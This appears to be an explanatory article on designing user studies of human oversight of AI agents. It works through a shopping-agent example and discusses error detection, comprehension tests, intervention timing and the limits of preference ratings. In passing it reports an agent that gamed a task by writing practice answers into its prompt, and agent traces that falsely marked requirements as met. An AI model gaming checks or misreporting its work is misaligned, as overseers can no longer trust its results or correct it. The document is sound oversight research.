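# Testing whether users understand and can intervene in an AI agent's actions, and why timing matters alongside preference

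## What the tests measure and why a rating is not enough

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment form. People use agents to shop, fill in spreadsheets and write software, and in most of these uses a person is still responsible for the result. That person watches the agent or checks on it from time to time, and should step in if something goes wrong. Researchers test this oversight by giving people an agent that makes a mistake and recording whether they notice the mistake, understand it and stop it soon enough. They often also ask participants to rate how much they liked or trusted the agent. These ratings are easier to collect, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people can oversee the agent.

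Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a 65-watt laptop charger for less than 40 dollars from a clearance shop that accepts no returns. The agent searches the shop, opens a product page and finds the 65-watt model sold out. It puts the same maker's 45-watt charger, which looks identical, into the basket. Then it goes to the checkout, fills in the address, picks a delivery date and pays. One user watches the whole time, while another goes to make lunch and comes back when the agent has reached the delivery page, or after it has paid.

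The trace is the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that either user can view. Oversight means following the agent, judging what it does and correcting it where needed. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define it similarly, as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while they run, to reduce risk sufficiently. An intervention is any user action that stops, redirects, corrects or takes over from the agent, such as pressing pause at the checkout, typing "not that one" or emptying the basket by hand.

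Comprehension here means how correctly a user can say what the agent did, why, and whether it was right, and it has to be established by a test. In the example, she would have to say that the agent chose a 45-watt charger because the other had sold out, and that this breaks her instruction. A preference rating is a user's stated liking, trust, confidence or sense of control, given on a scale or as a choice between systems. A score of six out of seven for "I understood what the agent was doing" is also a preference rating, because nobody has checked her opinion against the run.

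*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that operates a computer as a policy π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c). At step t, the agent picks an action a_t based on its internal state h_t, what it can observe of the software environment o_t, the user's goal g and her constraints c. The charger purchase in the example meets the loosely stated goal g but violates the constraints c. An automatic check for a completed order would pass it, and a user who only glanced at the confirmation page might too. The mistake costs her money because the agent placed the order, whereas in a chat window it would only have been text.

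### The chain from visible error to effective correction

Oversight prevents the harm if the error becomes visible, the user notices it, she understands that it matters, she acts, and her action takes effect before the harm is permanent.

Whether a user can see a mistake depends on the interface as much as on the agent. The product page gives the wattage in its title, but if the trace says only "added charger to basket", a user who relies on the trace can't catch a wrong wattage until the confirmation arrives. Chen and colleagues distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where the condition for it arose, and they point out that a tool's state may show only after the agent has called it successfully, which is too late when the tool is a payment form.

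Users can miss a visible error because they are reading another part of the screen or have left the room. They can also see the decisive detail without understanding it. For example, "45 W" means nothing to someone who does not know how much power her laptop draws. Before the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg, the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, according to slides from SA Technologies, the firm of human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. The slides treat detecting a system failure and understanding the system's state as separate problems, and a study of agents should too.

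To intervene, a user who understands what the agent is doing also needs a control that works and the willingness to use it. Langer and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access (the overseer can find out what she needs to know), causal power (she can change what happens), self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access roughly covers the steps in the chain up to understanding, and causal power covers the steps after it. Self-control and intentions help explain why a user who knows about the wrong charger and has a stop button may still let it go because she wants to be done.

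Whether the action works then depends on timing. The last reversible moment is the latest point at which the effect can still be undone or prevented. For the clearance charger, it is the moment of payment. Had the shop accepted returns, that moment would have come weeks later, and the same user with the same reaction time would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues observe that high-level actions, such as a single command or a call to another program, combine many small steps into one and make each mistake more consequential. If an agent buys through one such call, the user has no checkout page at which to stop it. Stopping an agent can also do harm. In the report by Langer and colleagues, a seminar group on autonomous driving asked whether a vehicle has a "safe state" at all and whether anyone can enforce it. A shopping agent has an obvious safe state before payment, but an agent halfway through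 reorganising a folder may not.

The success rates of the links in this chain multiply. If each of the five links holds in 90 per cent of the runs where the earlier links held, the whole chain holds in 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of runs. If the first four links hold at that rate but the user acts in time in only 30 per cent of the runs that get that far, the figure falls to about 20 per cent. A comprehension test would give the same score in both cases, since only the timing differs.

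The order is a simplification, because a user may stop the agent on a vague suspicion, or close the browser for an unrelated reason, and save her money without understanding what the agent was doing. A user who stops every run will also catch every error, but she will block every correct purchase too. Researchers therefore borrow from signal detection, a method that measures how well users tell good runs from bad ones separately from how readily they object.

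### Which link each measure tests

| Measure | Link it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own inspection of the trace, step by step | The error becomes visible, and from when | Whether anyone looks |
| A record of whether and when the user points out the error | The user notices it | Whether she knows why it matters |
| Questions about the run that have correct answers | She understands that it matters | Whether she would act on it during a run |
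| A log of stops, corrections and takeovers | She acts | Whether she acted for the right reason, and in time |
| The state of the task at the end, and the time left when the action took effect (the intervention margin) | The action takes effect before the harm is permanent | Which earlier link failed, if the harm occurred |
| Preference rating | None directly | All five links |

The last row holds because a rating can reflect only what the user noticed about the run, and whether she noticed the error is what's in doubt. A user who never noticed the wattage saw the agent find a charger for under 40 dollars without bothering her. If she gets the questionnaire before the parcel arrives, she has every reason to give high marks. A user who caught the mistake at the checkout saw the agent fail and had to do some work herself, so she may rate it lower. On ratings alone, an interface that hid the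 error could then beat one that exposed it. Researchers can't tell whether this happened unless they also measure what users caught, and in some user studies confidence and performance did diverge.

A low rating can still be a sign of a fault. Participants who report little sense of control may have been unable to find the stop button, and researchers can check the logs. This is weak evidence, though, because a slow agent or an ugly screen could produce the same low score, and a high score does not rule out the fault.

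Ratings are still useful, since asking users is the natural way to find out whether they like an interface. Someone who dislikes an interface may stop reading its trace or switch to an agent without one, and then nobody is overseeing the agent. If users catch errors equally well with two designs, it makes sense to consider which one they prefer. But a rating should not replace a measurement of how well users catch errors.

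The evaluation group at Langer and colleagues' seminar proposed measuring how effectively a support tool helps people detect problems, how long an intervention takes to resolve them, and whether the intervention follows the agreed protocol. For the overseers, the group listed knowledge, motivation, efficiency and cognitive load, and it recommended comparing interface designs with both quantitative and qualitative methods. The list does not include whether participants like or trust the system. These proposals came from a week of discussion, and the group did not report testing them.

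### Where the concern comes from

This worry predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. She argued that automation itself erodes the abilities both jobs need. Operators' skills decay without use, and so does their habit of recalling how the process behaves.

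She cited vigilance research from 1950 reporting that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Forcing them to attend does not reliably help. She noted that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A user who clicks "confirm" at every step of a purchase may be doing something similar.

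Taking over is also difficult because it takes time to understand what is happening. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who has to act quickly, without that time, can do so only on minimum information. The user who returns from lunch to find the agent on the delivery page is in the same position, with perhaps a few seconds to respond.

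Automatic control can also hide its own failures. A controller that compensates for a drifting variable hides the drift until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An agent that smoothly replaces a sold-out charger with a similar one likewise hides the fact that the first was unavailable.

She wrote that the human monitor has "an impossible task". If a computer has the job because it decides better or faster than a person, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. This applies less to the charger, where the user knows exactly what she wanted, than to an agent writing code that its user could not have written.

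*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument about industrial plant operators that rests on other people's studies. The half-hour limit has little bearing on a four-minute purchase, but it may well apply to someone who supervises agents all day. In an experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored specialist knowledge, and examined how people coped when it failed. Low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is going on and what will come next, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept while working with the automation was a major factor in how much awareness they lost, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was the shift from active to passive processing.

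An expert system from the 1990s differs greatly from an agent that browses and pays, so the size of the effect does not carry over. But the harm appeared in decision time, and a study that scored only the final decisions could have missed it. Later work looked for a remedy in how people and computers divide the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored several degrees of human and computer control in a dynamic control task, on the idea that people who keep part of the work stay more aware of the rest. Agents that pause at a checkpoint and ask the user to confirm their work apply a modest version of this idea.

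### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns a version of this concern into a legal duty by requiring that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, version of 27 July 2026). As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as a duty on providers to enable awareness, which is less than a duty to prevent the bias. The article sets no time within which a stop must take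 effect, and it does not mention user satisfaction. It also does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment and creditworthiness (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The date for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. The Act does not oblige private end-users to carry out oversight, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, so Article 14 suggests abilities to test in the charger purchase but sets no legal standard for it.

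## Designing the tasks, the agent's errors and the comparison

To turn the charger purchase into an experiment, a researcher has to decide what the user is doing while the agent works, what kind of agent the user faces, which mistakes the agent makes and which other interface to include for comparison. These choices constrain one another. For instance, a researcher can easily show a recording of the purchase to a hundred people, but none of them can stop the payment.

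### The oversight situation

A user can review the agent's plan before it starts, watch it work, answer checkpoints or review the finished run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) found much the same range in interviews with 17 experienced developers. According to the summary in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the developers did little live monitoring and more reviewing afterwards. A study that keeps developers watching every step of a coding agent would therefore test something they seldom do. But if the agent is making a purchase that can't be returned, reviewing it afterwards is too late, so the study has to have the user present while the agent runs.

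The situation also limits which errors a user can catch. A plan review can reveal that the agent intends to use the wrong shop, but not that it will switch to a 45-watt charger, because the review happens before the agent finds that the other one has sold out. A review of the finished run tests whether the user notices and understands the switch, but gives no data on timing. At a checkpoint the agent chooses the moment, so the researcher learns what the user notices when asked, but not whether she would have checked without being prompted.

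When participants watch the agent live, a study can test every step from a visible error to an effective correction, but watching is hard work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on a screen split between its written plan and its actions. Eight of them described switching back and forth between the two, and they often missed actions because the display changed so fast.

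How well users oversee an agent also depends on what else they have to do. In the first study of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave participants three tasks to run at once to encourage multitasking, and many participants said they would want to leave such an agent running while they did something else. In the charger study, participants would sort a pile of e-mail while the agent worked, as a substitute for the user's lunch. Without a second task, the study would measure only the best case, in which users can give the agent their full attention.

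### Live, replayed and simulated agents

Testing the real system live, with whatever mistakes it makes, is the most realistic option and the hardest to analyse. In that first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a technology firm used Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a browser. Among the attempts that finished, user and agent together failed in one of nine at putting a pizza in a basket, five of ten at collecting tuna recipes and ten of twelve at comparing aquarium ticket prices. Participants could edit the plan and change their goal, so the researchers had to judge each result against that person's revised goal.

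With a live agent, the interface can also change how many errors there are to catch. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a live web environment, the oversight strategy affected people's exposure to problematic actions more reliably than their success in correcting them. Suppose 40 people use each of two interfaces. With the first, the agent picks the wrong charger for 30 people, and 15 of them stop it. With the second, it picks the wrong charger for ten people, and five of them stop it. Both groups catch half the errors, but the first ends up with 15 wrong chargers and the second with five. A report of such a study therefore needs both the exposure rate and the catch rate among exposed users.

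The second figure no longer comes from a randomised comparison, because the errors that remain after a better plan may be the harder ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has a similar problem, because the rules participants wrote for an agent determined which permission prompts they later saw. The paper therefore treats the comparison of prompts as a conditional association, not an effect of the assigned condition.

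Replaying a recorded run removes this problem. Wu and colleagues ran an agent on workplace tasks, picked runs that had gone wrong and replayed them, so everyone assigned to a task saw the same run and the same error. But a recording cannot respond to the user. If she types "not that one" and the agent pays anyway, she learns that intervening is pointless, so replay is suitable mainly for finished runs.

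A simulated agent can react to what participants do, within limits. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, researchers produce some of the system's behaviour while the participant treats it as working software. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, for early research on how people experience these agents. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a simulated environment with fixed execution times and accuracy, because real agents vary widely in both. Participants could open any past step and mark it as the first wrong one, and the agent then redid everything after it.

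Researchers who simulate an interface risk giving it information that no real system would have. In their later studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used real runs but wrote the highlights and checklists by hand. They followed the agent's own account even where it was false, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a tick. A checklist based on the truth would have revealed the agent's errors to participants.

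For the charger, a scripted agent in a copy of the shop would be enough, with a branch for each thing the user might do: pause the agent, correct it, take over or do nothing.

### Choosing the errors

The script also fixes when the 45-watt charger first appears on the screen, so the researcher can measure detection latency from that moment. Someone has to inspect every run to find natural errors, and may overlook the same details as the participants. A sensible compromise is to plant errors copied from real failures, as Zhou and colleagues did. Their shopping agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item, their image editor applied a wrong mask, and their cooking-game agent went to the wrong ingredient dispenser.

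Sometimes the mistake is in the prompt. This was true of two of the four runs that Wu and colleagues used in their main sessions. In one, the prompt mixed up which news articles should go to a chat channel and which to a spreadsheet, and the agent followed it. A user who compares such a run only with the prompt will find nothing wrong. To notice the error, she has to remember what she originally wanted.

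*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separated silent from visible errors. Its coding agent delivered correct code, code with a defect that passed the automatic checks, or code with a defect that failed the checks and triggered a comment exposing the problem. The failed check tests whether people respond to a warning. Buying the wrong charger triggers no warning, so a study of such purchases needs silent errors.

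An error's position in the run matters because an early error leaves more time to react and also more later work that depends on it. Zhou and colleagues placed errors early, midway or late, and found that their checkpoints saved much time on early errors but added a little on late ones. Testing only early errors would have overstated the benefit. In the charger task, the researcher can easily vary reversibility by changing only the shop's returns policy. Before collecting data, she should determine the last moment at which the error can be reversed in each version.

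Participants also have to agree that what the agent did was an error. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but thought that was probably good enough. During the second study, the researchers realised that "insufficient information" was a defensible answer for several tasks, and they decided which tasks these were before the analysis. The brief for the charger task should therefore state that the laptop needs at least 65 watts to charge.

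Some runs must be correct, because otherwise the study can't distinguish users who spot errors from users who suspect everything. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through all the terms and conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* avoids rewarding this habit by reporting the share of overreaching actions blocked separately from the share of required actions completed. Wu and colleagues had no correct runs, so a participant who declared every task a failure would have scored 100 per cent. The best correct runs include a harmless surprise, such as the right charger in an unexpected colour.

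### How often the agent should be wrong

Suppose a real shopping agent gets one purchase in fifty wrong. If a researcher makes it get every second purchase wrong, the same user will be more alert in the study than at home.

Even a perfectly attentive user would let more errors through when errors are rare. Let p be the share of runs that contain an error. A user who wants to make as few wrong calls as possible should object only when what she sees is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely in a faulty run as in a correct one. If half the runs are wrong, that threshold is 1, so any evidence leaning towards an error is enough. If one in fifty is wrong, it is 49. If missing an error is ten times as bad as stopping a run needlessly, the threshold falls from 49 to 4.9, which is still well above the 0.1 that applies in a laboratory study where half the runs are wrong. Fading attention adds to this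 effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies to agents Bainbridge's irony that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, which reanalyses experiments where students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones on average. As the share of cancerous cells rose, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. They knew the share before each block, so the experiments do not separate the effect of what they expected from the effect of what they experienced.

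A second experiment, with 290 users of a labelling platform, varied the images on which people got feedback. Cancerous cells made up either 20 or 50 per cent of those images, but always 20 per cent of the separate test images. When 20 per cent of the feedback images were cancerous, users missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells in the test images. When the share was 50 per cent, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. A practice session full of planted errors could likewise lead users of an agent to miss fewer errors and raise more false alarms. The effect may differ in size, because judging a cell is much simpler than following a purchase and the platform gave feedback throughout.

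The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues shows something similar with an agent. Four of each participant's six tasks contained a defect. Participants fixed 27.8 per cent of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4 per cent in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three solutions. Practice may explain some of that gain. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Alertness may therefore fade within a single task, but the numbers are small and overall catch rates before and after a visible failure were almost identical (39 and 40 per cent), so this needs a larger test.

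Instructions also affect how participants behave. Asking "Is this result correct?" suggests that it might not be. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, a fair warning but more than many products give. Errors may also discourage people from using the agent at all. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) preregistered the hypotheses that seeing more errors makes people use an AI tool less, and that errors on easy tasks reduce use more than errors on hard ones.

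Realistic error rates require many runs. If one run in ten is wrong, a researcher who needs 167 faulty runs per interface has to stage 1,670. A more efficient design gives each person several correct purchases and then a single wrong one. The instructions repeat whatever warning the product carries, the practice runs contain no errors, and the researcher explains the deception afterwards. If a study includes several errors per person, the first deserves a separate analysis because no earlier error has made participants suspicious.

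### The comparison

A catch rate of 60 per cent means little without another interface to compare it with. The natural baseline is the interface people would otherwise use. Zhou and colleagues compared their checkpoints with a single confirmation at the end because most current agents work that way. The comparison shows whether their schedule beats the usual practice, but not whether it beats checkpoints at regular intervals, which they examined only in simulations. If the new interface adds several features at once, as the final design by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did with its checklist, highlights and links, the researcher can't attribute the result to any one of them.

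In a within-participants study, each person uses both interfaces, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. The drawback is that what people learn from the first interface carries over to the second. Someone who discovers the wrong charger with the first interface will check wattages with the second. A between-participants study, in which each person sees only one interface, avoids this but needs more people. It is usually the better choice for a test that depends on surprise.

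Counterbalancing (varying the order systematically across participants) spreads carry-over evenly. For three tasks, a Williams design uses all six possible orders, so each task appears equally often in each position and directly after each of the others. Zhou and colleagues used one for their three kinds of task and separately varied which form of confirmation came first. Counterbalancing does not help if carry-over is stronger from one interface than another, for example if people learn what to look for from a clear interface but learn nothing from a poor one. Researchers can check for this by comparing results from only the first interface each participant used.

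Differences in task difficulty can also distort the comparison. In the coding study, participants fixed 8 per cent of silent defects on one task and 75 per cent on another, a far larger gap than most interfaces could produce. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave each of three designs its own tasks, so a design could score well because its tasks were easier. In their third, they rotated two task sets, each with two correct and two incorrect results, across both interfaces. A pilot helps to match the difficulty of such sets, provided its data stay out of the main analysis.

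| Study | Situation | Agent | Wrong runs | Comparison | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | Live, several tasks at once | Live | 16 of 31 finished attempts, natural errors | None | 12 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Finished run | Recorded, with hand-made annotations | 4 of 8 per person, natural errors | Existing trace, within participants | 12 |
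| Zhou and colleagues | Checkpoints | Simulated | 6 of 7 per person, planted errors | One check at the end, within participants | 48 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code, open to correction | Coding agent with prepared defects | 4 of 6 per person, half of them silent | Correct, silent and visible, within participants | 36 |
| Wu and colleagues | Finished run | Replayed | All, natural errors | Chat alone or with workflow graph, within participants | 20 |

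At least half the runs were wrong in each of these studies, so participants probably caught a larger share of errors than people who encounter one a month would.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose users catch the wrong charger half the time with the old interface, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 65 per cent. By convention she accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where there is none and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one, which is called the power of the study. The standard approximation for two proportions gives the number of observations per interface:

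n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

In this calculation, 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. The study thus needs 334 people if each judges one faulty run. Correct runs do not count towards this number because they contain no errors to catch.

When each person judges several faulty runs, their answers are correlated because a careful person tends to be careful every time. A fourth answer from one person therefore adds less information than a first answer from someone new. If m is the number of runs per person and ρ the correlation between one person's answers, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four runs and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the study needs 67 people per interface instead of the 42 that would be enough if the answers were independent.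 When everyone uses both interfaces, differences in general carefulness cancel out and the number can be smaller. But people still differ in how much an interface helps them, and more runs per person do not remove that variation.

The analysis has to account for repeated trials from the same person. Zhou and colleagues report t(143) = 5.52 for the time their checkpoints saved, which treats 144 pairs of trials as independent although they came from 48 people. Even if each person's three pairs had been identical, t would only fall to about 3.2, so the result would still be significant, but a weaker one might not be. Dissanayake and colleagues got p = .023 for the fading of alertness when they counted tasks and .046 when they shuffled whole participants, and they relied on the second. Wu and colleagues fitted a model with a separate baseline for each participant and terms for task and session.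 Planted errors are also a sample, so a study with 500 people and four errors can teach a researcher a great deal about those four errors but much less about others.

The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve participants, too few to settle a moderate difference between two interfaces. It yielded 48 judgements per interface, half of them on incorrect results. Even with 48 independent judgements of faulty runs per interface, a study would detect a rise in accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent only about one time in three. The standardised effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.52 to 0.94, which is consistent with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. They reported these intervals because they knew the power was low.

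A small study is better at exposing large failures and the reasons behind them. If none of twelve people notices the wrong charger, the 95 per cent interval for the true catch rate runs from zero to about 26 per cent, which is enough to reject an interface meant to make the error obvious. A difficulty that affects a quarter of users has a 97 per cent chance of turning up at least once among twelve people.

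### Signs of a faulty design

An error cannot reveal a difference between two interfaces if everyone catches it with both or no one catches it with either. Wu and colleagues came close to both extremes. None of five participants recognised one failed task with the chat interface, and all five recognised another with the workflow graph. The odds of success on those two tasks differed by an estimated factor of 85, a sign of how unstable such estimates become when success rates are near zero or 100 per cent.

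When no one catches an error, the researcher should show the run to a few people who have been told it contains one. If they can't find it either, the interface never displayed the decisive detail. If they find it at once, the original participants' failure to notice it is a real finding about attention. When everyone catches the error, it was probably too obvious or the brief gave it away. Asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was about will often show which.

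Other warning signs appear in the logs. If participants stop many purchases in runs where the agent made no error, that suggests they were hunting for errors. A catch rate that rises from run to run suggests they learned to look for them. If an interface's whole advantage comes from one task, the result may reflect that task rather than the interface. If participants find the planted error but defend it as acceptable, the brief was unclear, and counting those cases as misses would wrongly blame the interface.

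## Measuring whether users understand what the agent did

After a participant watches the agent buy the 45-watt charger, or comes back to find it bought, a researcher can test her understanding by asking factual questions about the run, asking whether the result is correct, having her explain the run in her own words, or giving her a new task that depends on understanding the old one. She can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, she might remember every page the agent visited and still wrongly think it bought the right charger.

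Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe the overseer's job using Endsley's situation awareness: noticing what happened, understanding its significance and anticipating what may follow. Here the user would notice the 45 watts, understand that this is too little for her laptop, and expect the agent to pay for it on a later page. Factual questions mainly test whether she noticed. Asking her for a verdict or an explanation also tests whether she understood, and a follow-up task can test whether she knows what the agent is likely to do next time.

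### Factual questions about the run

A factual question, such as which charger the agent put in the basket, has an answer that the researcher can look up in the record of the run. The score is the share of correct answers, often reported with the time taken per question.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) used such questions to compare their own interface for following long runs with the agent's standard dashboard. The agent had worked for 19 to 40 minutes on research tasks such as training an image classifier. For each of four runs, they wrote 14 or 15 questions about what the agent did overall, how it spent its time, which files it produced, which commands it ran and what went wrong. Eight participants each answered the questions for one run in the new interface and for a different run in the dashboard. They averaged 90 seconds per question and 93 per cent correct with the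 new interface, compared with 145 seconds and 80 per cent with the dashboard. The accuracy gain amounts to about two questions per run, though part of it comes from one score of 50 per cent with the dashboard.

Zhao and colleagues used an exact test because they had only eight participants. If the interface made no difference, each person's result could equally well have gone the other way, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns. Only six of these would show a time difference at least as large as the one observed, so p = 0.023. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but eight similar people and four runs provide little basis for estimating how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

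The quiz also included directions to the relevant information in each interface. This kept unfamiliarity with the screens from distorting the comparison, but it means the study measured how well people look up a fact once they know it matters, a hint that users at home don't get. If a researcher asks "What is the wattage of the charger in the basket?", almost anyone will find the answer and see the problem, including people who had missed it.

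It is better to write comprehension questions about the decisions that affected the outcome, because some facts about a run don't matter much. In one of the four runs, the agent was supposed to improve a prompt for answering medical questions, but it broke its instructions by writing the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It scored 1.00 on the practice questions and 0.42 on the test. A participant could correctly say how many minutes each stage took without noticing that the agent had broken its instructions.

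The answer key for a comprehension test needs checking. To test language models that monitor agents, Sun and colleagues made 500 software changes that altered documented behaviour without causing existing tests to fail. Human reviewers checked the explanation of each change, and after double review they agreed on 468 of them. Zhao and colleagues found after their study that one question had no correct answer and two others each had two defensible answers. A pilot with a few people who knew the run well would probably have caught these problems.

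In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs of a coding agent. The questions covered what the agent had done, where the error was and what had caused it. Participants got 95 per cent right with a visual display of the run, against 76 per cent with the agent's ordinary terminal output. Separate scores for each kind of question would be more informative than these combined ones, because asking where the error is reveals that there is one.

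Guessing inflates scores when questions have few answer options. In a small case study, *VibeJam* (2026) tested people on websites they had built with a coding agent. They scored 0.76, where guessing would give 0.50. Corrected for guessing, that is (0.76 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.52 of the possible improvement over chance. On questions about which functions the code contained, they scored 0.625, or 0.25 after the same correction.

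A language model wrote the questions for *VibeJam*. This suits studies with a live agent, where each participant sees a different run and so needs a different quiz, but the questions may be easier for one group than for another. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), which compares users of coding agents with users of chatbots, includes a check for this. The researchers tested whether the answers marked correct appeared in each person's code and the wrong ones did not. This held in 99 per cent of cases for chatbot users and 100 per cent for agent users. They also read samples of questions from both groups side by side.

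Researchers can also ask participants to list what the agent did without showing them any options. Wu and colleagues scored such lists on precision, the share of listed items that were right, and recall, the share of true items that the participant listed. With the workflow graph, a diagram of the finished run's connected steps, people recalled 94 per cent of the main steps, against 78 per cent with the chat alone. Precision was 98 per cent with the graph and 95 per cent with the chat. Chat users therefore left out some steps but rarely invented any. On predefined questions about how the agent had carried out the task, participants scored 82 per cent with the graph and 57 per cent with the chat.

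### A verdict on the result

A verdict is the participant's answer to the question "Is this result correct?" It comes closest to the decision a user has to make when a run ends, and it is easy to score if the brief defines what counts as correct. Wu and colleagues rightly asked for the verdict before asking about steps and tools, because a question about the wattage would alert a participant who had not thought about it.

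In their study, participants recognised the failed run in 15 of 23 sessions with the workflow graph (65 per cent) and in 7 of 23 with the chat alone (30 per cent). Participants using the graph could recall nearly all of the agent's steps, yet they still accepted a failed run about a third of the time. A researcher who measured only recall would have thought they understood the runs very well.

The graph helped most when the error changed the structure of the run. When the two groups of news articles went to the wrong places, five of six participants recognised the failure with the graph and one of six without it. When the agent mistook a fictional place in a CV for a European one, the graph showed an ordinary screening step, and three of six participants recognised the failure with the graph and two of six without it. The wrong charger is the second kind of error, because "add charger to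 basket" is the right step with the wrong content. A study that plants only structural errors would make a graph look more useful than it is for purchases like this one.

Wu and colleagues also coded screen recordings to see how people reached their verdicts. Participants who looked only at the agent's output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who looked at both the output and the graph but didn't compare them were right in 4 of 8. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt, were right in 17 of 23. Comparing sources may well help, but careful people probably do it more often, and people who suspect an error have a reason to do it. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to instruct a randomly chosen half of the participants to compare sources.

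A correct verdict does not prove that a user understood what the agent did. If half the runs are wrong, someone who guesses will be right half the time. Another user may be right to reject the charger purchase, but do so only because the delivery date seems late. It therefore helps to ask users for their reasons, and to credit them with understanding only if they name the wattage as the problem. A rejection for another reason still counts in a separate tally of purchases stopped, since it would have saved the user the money.

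### An explanation in the user's own words

Asking participants to explain in their own words what the agent did gives them fewer hints than a quiz, because they have to decide what is worth mentioning, but their explanations are hard to score.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, had 16 people do one spreadsheet task with Pista, an agent that pauses at each step to show the formula and the reason for it. They did another task with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted the segments of each explanation that

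- named a step or an outcome,
- explained why a change happened,
- mentioned a formula or a piece of logic,
- pointed out where the agent went wrong, or
- specified a particular column, cell or value.

The average count was 4.38 with Pista and 2.94 with the simpler version (p = 0.015). Yet participants completed about half of the subtasks with both, 53 per cent with Pista and 50 per cent with the simpler version.

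The count measures how much relevant detail people mention, not whether they are right about what matters. Pointing out the agent's mistake earns one point, the same as naming a column. Pista had also just shown participants the formulas with explanations, so they had more to repeat. Sabouri and colleagues observed that people who used the simpler version mostly talked about errors, which are arguably what an overseer most needs to understand.

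For the charger purchase, such a count would favour the wrong user. Suppose one participant says that the agent searched the shop, opened the product page, added the charger to the basket, filled in the address and paid. Another says that it bought the 45-watt charger because the 65-watt one had sold out. The first would score higher for naming more steps, even though only the second has understood the purchase. A better scheme lists in advance the points a good explanation must contain: the agent bought the 45-watt charger, it did so because the other model had sold out, and the purchase broke the user's instruction. The researcher also records false statements, so that a long, confident but mistaken account does not score well.

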